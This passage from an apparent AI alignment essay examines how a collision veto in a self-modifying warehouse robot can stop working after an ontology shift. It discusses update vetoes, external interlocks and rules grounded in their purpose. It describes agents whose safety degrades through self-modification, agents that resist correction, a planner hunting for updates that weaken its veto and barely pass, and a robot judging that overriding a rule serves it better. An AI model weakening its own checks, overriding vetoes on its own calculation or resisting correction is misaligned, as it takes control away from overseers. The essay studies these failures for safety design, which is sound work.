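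We find the reply convincing for goals, but it doesn't carry over to the warehouse veto. Marian's goal is a future state of the wall, and keeping the goal helps bring that state about. The veto only checks the current plan for collisions, and letting the veto lapse isn't a collision. A comment on *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard* makes a similar distinction about an AI that builds its own successor. An AI that wants more people to live will build a successor that wants the same, but one that only prefers not to commit murder itself needn't pass that preference on.

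Another commenter found this strange, because an agent's future self is also a successor, and a person with real integrity who was asked to build a successor would try to give it the same integrity. The first commenter agreed that this could work if the agent also had higher-level preferences about keeping its norms, but said that nobody knows how to build such preferences to survive large gains in intelligence and learning. The warehouse veto has no such preferences to support it.

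Research on agents that update their own memory, tools or model weights gives some indirect support. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined along every path of self-modification it examined. On one test, the rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% for SEAgent, which works through a computer screen. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain that safety could decline without hostile intent because the agent keeps updates that proved useful, and usefulness is not evidence that the safety assumptions behind them still hold. They also found little evidence on whether a repair reaches everything that later versions inherit.

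Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, come closest to describing the loss of a trigger concept. They argue that an agent that edits itself for performance may remove parts of its representation that seem redundant for reward but are needed to represent harm or consent, possibly without performing any worse. When people later correct it about harm, it treats the correction as noise or as an isolated exception. They support this with theory and a small synthetic study, and haven't shown it in a deployed system.

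### Rescuing the utility function

Even an agent that noticed the problem would have to decide whether to keep the old value. Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that by default it should keep it. In his example, people value warmth for its own sake and want the world itself to be warm. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing moving particles gives nobody a warm feeling, so some people conclude that heat doesn't exist and neither does anything they valued. Yudkowsky replies that heat was made of moving particles all along. Warm water is still warm, and people should attach their old feelings to the new description.

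Yudkowsky offers this as advice about what to value, not as a prediction. The article compares three agents. The first is confused because it values warmth and can't find any in its new physics. The second has erased its feelings about warmth. The third values the motion of particles the way it used to value warmth. The second and third agents are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other, so wanting to be consistent gives the confused agent no reason to prefer either outcome. Yudkowsky appeals instead to intuitions the confused agent still has, in particular that it would make little sense to end up valuing nothing.

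Someone who mistakenly decides that warmth is an illusion still has the old feelings, so they may later change their mind. Yudkowsky suggests we are perhaps lucky that we can't rewrite our own code. A self-modifying agent that deleted a prohibition would have no remaining motive to restore it.

The warehouse robot doesn't detect any conflict. Its planner ranks routes, its veto clears them, and no module compares what the veto used to block with what it blocks now. A designer would have to add a way to detect the conflict, such as a check that reports one whenever a trigger concept loses its match.

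Rebinding to the nearest match can also be a mistake. Yudkowsky imagines people who have come to believe that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid makes warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they should go back to the feeling they had before the false theory and attach it to what heat really is, rather than value whatever is most similar to caloric, perhaps electricity.

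The same can happen to a veto. Suppose designers who believe foul air spreads disease build a hospital robot with a veto on carrying foul air out of a sickroom. The robot then adopts a model that includes bacteria. In the new model, the nearest match for "foul air" is gas that smells bad. If the robot redefines the veto to match, it blocks a cart of smelly laundry but permits a tray of odourless, contaminated instruments. To repair the veto correctly, the robot has to know that it was meant to prevent infection.

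### Rules understood by their reasons

An agent that understands the purpose of a rule can reapply it in new terms. If the warehouse robot knows that its veto exists to keep people from getting hurt, it can work out that a vest on a hook can't be injured and that a visitor without a vest can. It could also work out that boxes sliding into the next aisle pose the same kind of danger, even though the original rule never covered them.

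One commenter on AI safety used to think that rules would do little to restrain a capable agent, because the parts of the agent that pursue outcomes would find a way around any rule that training had added. For example, an assistant told to ask permission before doing anything creative would always ask, but it would ask in the way most likely to get a yes.

Nearly three years later, the same commenter had partly changed their mind. They had assumed that a prohibition must be either a dumb, fixed rule or a goal that the agent maximises. But an agent could use its full intelligence to judge whether a new strategy breaks the spirit of a rule. People do this with honesty, without trying to make as many honest statements as possible. The commenter still saw three problems. Training for profit would reward an agent for bending its rules. Some rules are hard to make sense of, such as deferring to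 people whom the agent could persuade of anything. And an agent's notion of honesty might have odd gaps, so that a strategy any outsider would call dishonest looks fine to the agent and outperforms the rest.

Someone replied that following the spirit of a rule means understanding why people made it, which is already reasoning about consequences. They guessed that an agent will keep respecting a rule as it improves itself only if it understands those reasons. This seems plausible to us and fits the finding that Claude's restrictions generalised better when training included the reasons for them.

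A veto that relies on the planner's own model loses its independence from the planner's mistakes. Suppose the robot's planner mistakes a standing worker for shelving in one encounter out of 100. If a separate veto misses one person in 50, and its mistakes are independent of the planner's, both fail together in one encounter out of 5,000. If the veto instead uses the planner's model to identify people, it repeats the planner's mistake, and the failure rate is again one in 100. The veto is then least useful when the agent's judgment is wrong, which is when people most need it.

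An agent that knows the purpose of a rule can also decide that an exception would serve that purpose better. The robot might calculate that running over one person's foot to deliver medicine on time would prevent more injuries than it caused, and designers install a veto to keep it from acting on such calculations.

As a compromise, the agent could use the veto's purpose only when it changes models, and only to decide what the trigger concept refers to. It would propose a new labelling function, people would check it, and the veto would then apply it mechanically to every plan. The agent's judgment would still affect the result, but only once per model change and in a form that people can test, rather than on every delivery where a detour would add 25 seconds.

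### A second veto to protect the first

Designers could also give the robot an "update veto", which blocks any software change that would stop the collision veto from working. It has the advantage of acting before the switch, when all the old concepts still work. For the occupancy model, it could run the collision veto on the new model's states, find that the query for objects has no answer, and refuse the installation.

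How well self-repair works depends on how the designers define a working veto. The simplest rule forbids edits to the collision veto's code, but switching to the occupancy model leaves that code unchanged, so the rule permits the switch. A test of whether the robot still obeys its constraint would pass vacuously. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that satisfying a constraint is meaningful only relative to the specified constraint and model.

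A better rule requires the collision veto to keep giving the same verdicts on stored cases, as the gate on model changes did. But several readings of "person" may fit those cases equally well, as in the orange vest example. To tell them apart, the update veto needs some notion of "same meaning" that goes beyond the cases, and it would have to apply that notion to a model nobody has seen before.

"Same meaning" is then a trigger concept too, and it can also stop applying. Suppose the robot represents its own software as a list of modules, and the update veto looks up the collision veto in that list. A change to the floor model alone wouldn't affect the lookup, so the two vetoes needn't fail together. But the robot might later adopt a more accurate model of itself, as a single network with no separate modules. The update veto would then find no collision veto to protect and would permit any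 later update. A third veto could protect the second, but it would depend on its own concepts, which could also stop applying.

The designers could instead require every change to preserve both vetoes, as judged by the versions in force just before it. Everitt and colleagues' proof uses similar reasoning, showing that each policy an agent chooses will choose well in turn, but it assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. If each change has a 99% chance of preserving both vetoes, the chance that they survive 50 changes is about 61%. An update veto that lets each change alter the verdicts on 0.5% of cases could also allow a drift of up to 10% over 20 changes, unless it checks each version against the original cases. And a planner that gains from a weaker collision veto has a reason to look for changes that weaken it and barely pass.

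A strict update veto would prevent engineers from extending the collision veto to cover sliding boxes, because that would change what the collision veto means. Everitt and colleagues describe the same difficulty with realistic agents, which resist correction even when their designers made a mistake in the original utility function. An exception for authorised changes would help, but the robot would then need a concept of authorisation that remains intact after the shift.

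Wang and colleagues say an agent may be able to change the part of itself that accepts or rejects changes. They allow for an external interlock that decides which changes the agent can commit. For the robot, this could be a separate computer that applies the gate on model changes and holds the installation files until a new model passes. This computer can work without a model of the warehouse or the robot's software, so an ontology shift inside the robot can't make it stop working. But people still have to supply its test cases. Whether an agent could preserve a safety property through repeated changes without human input is still an open question, according to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*.
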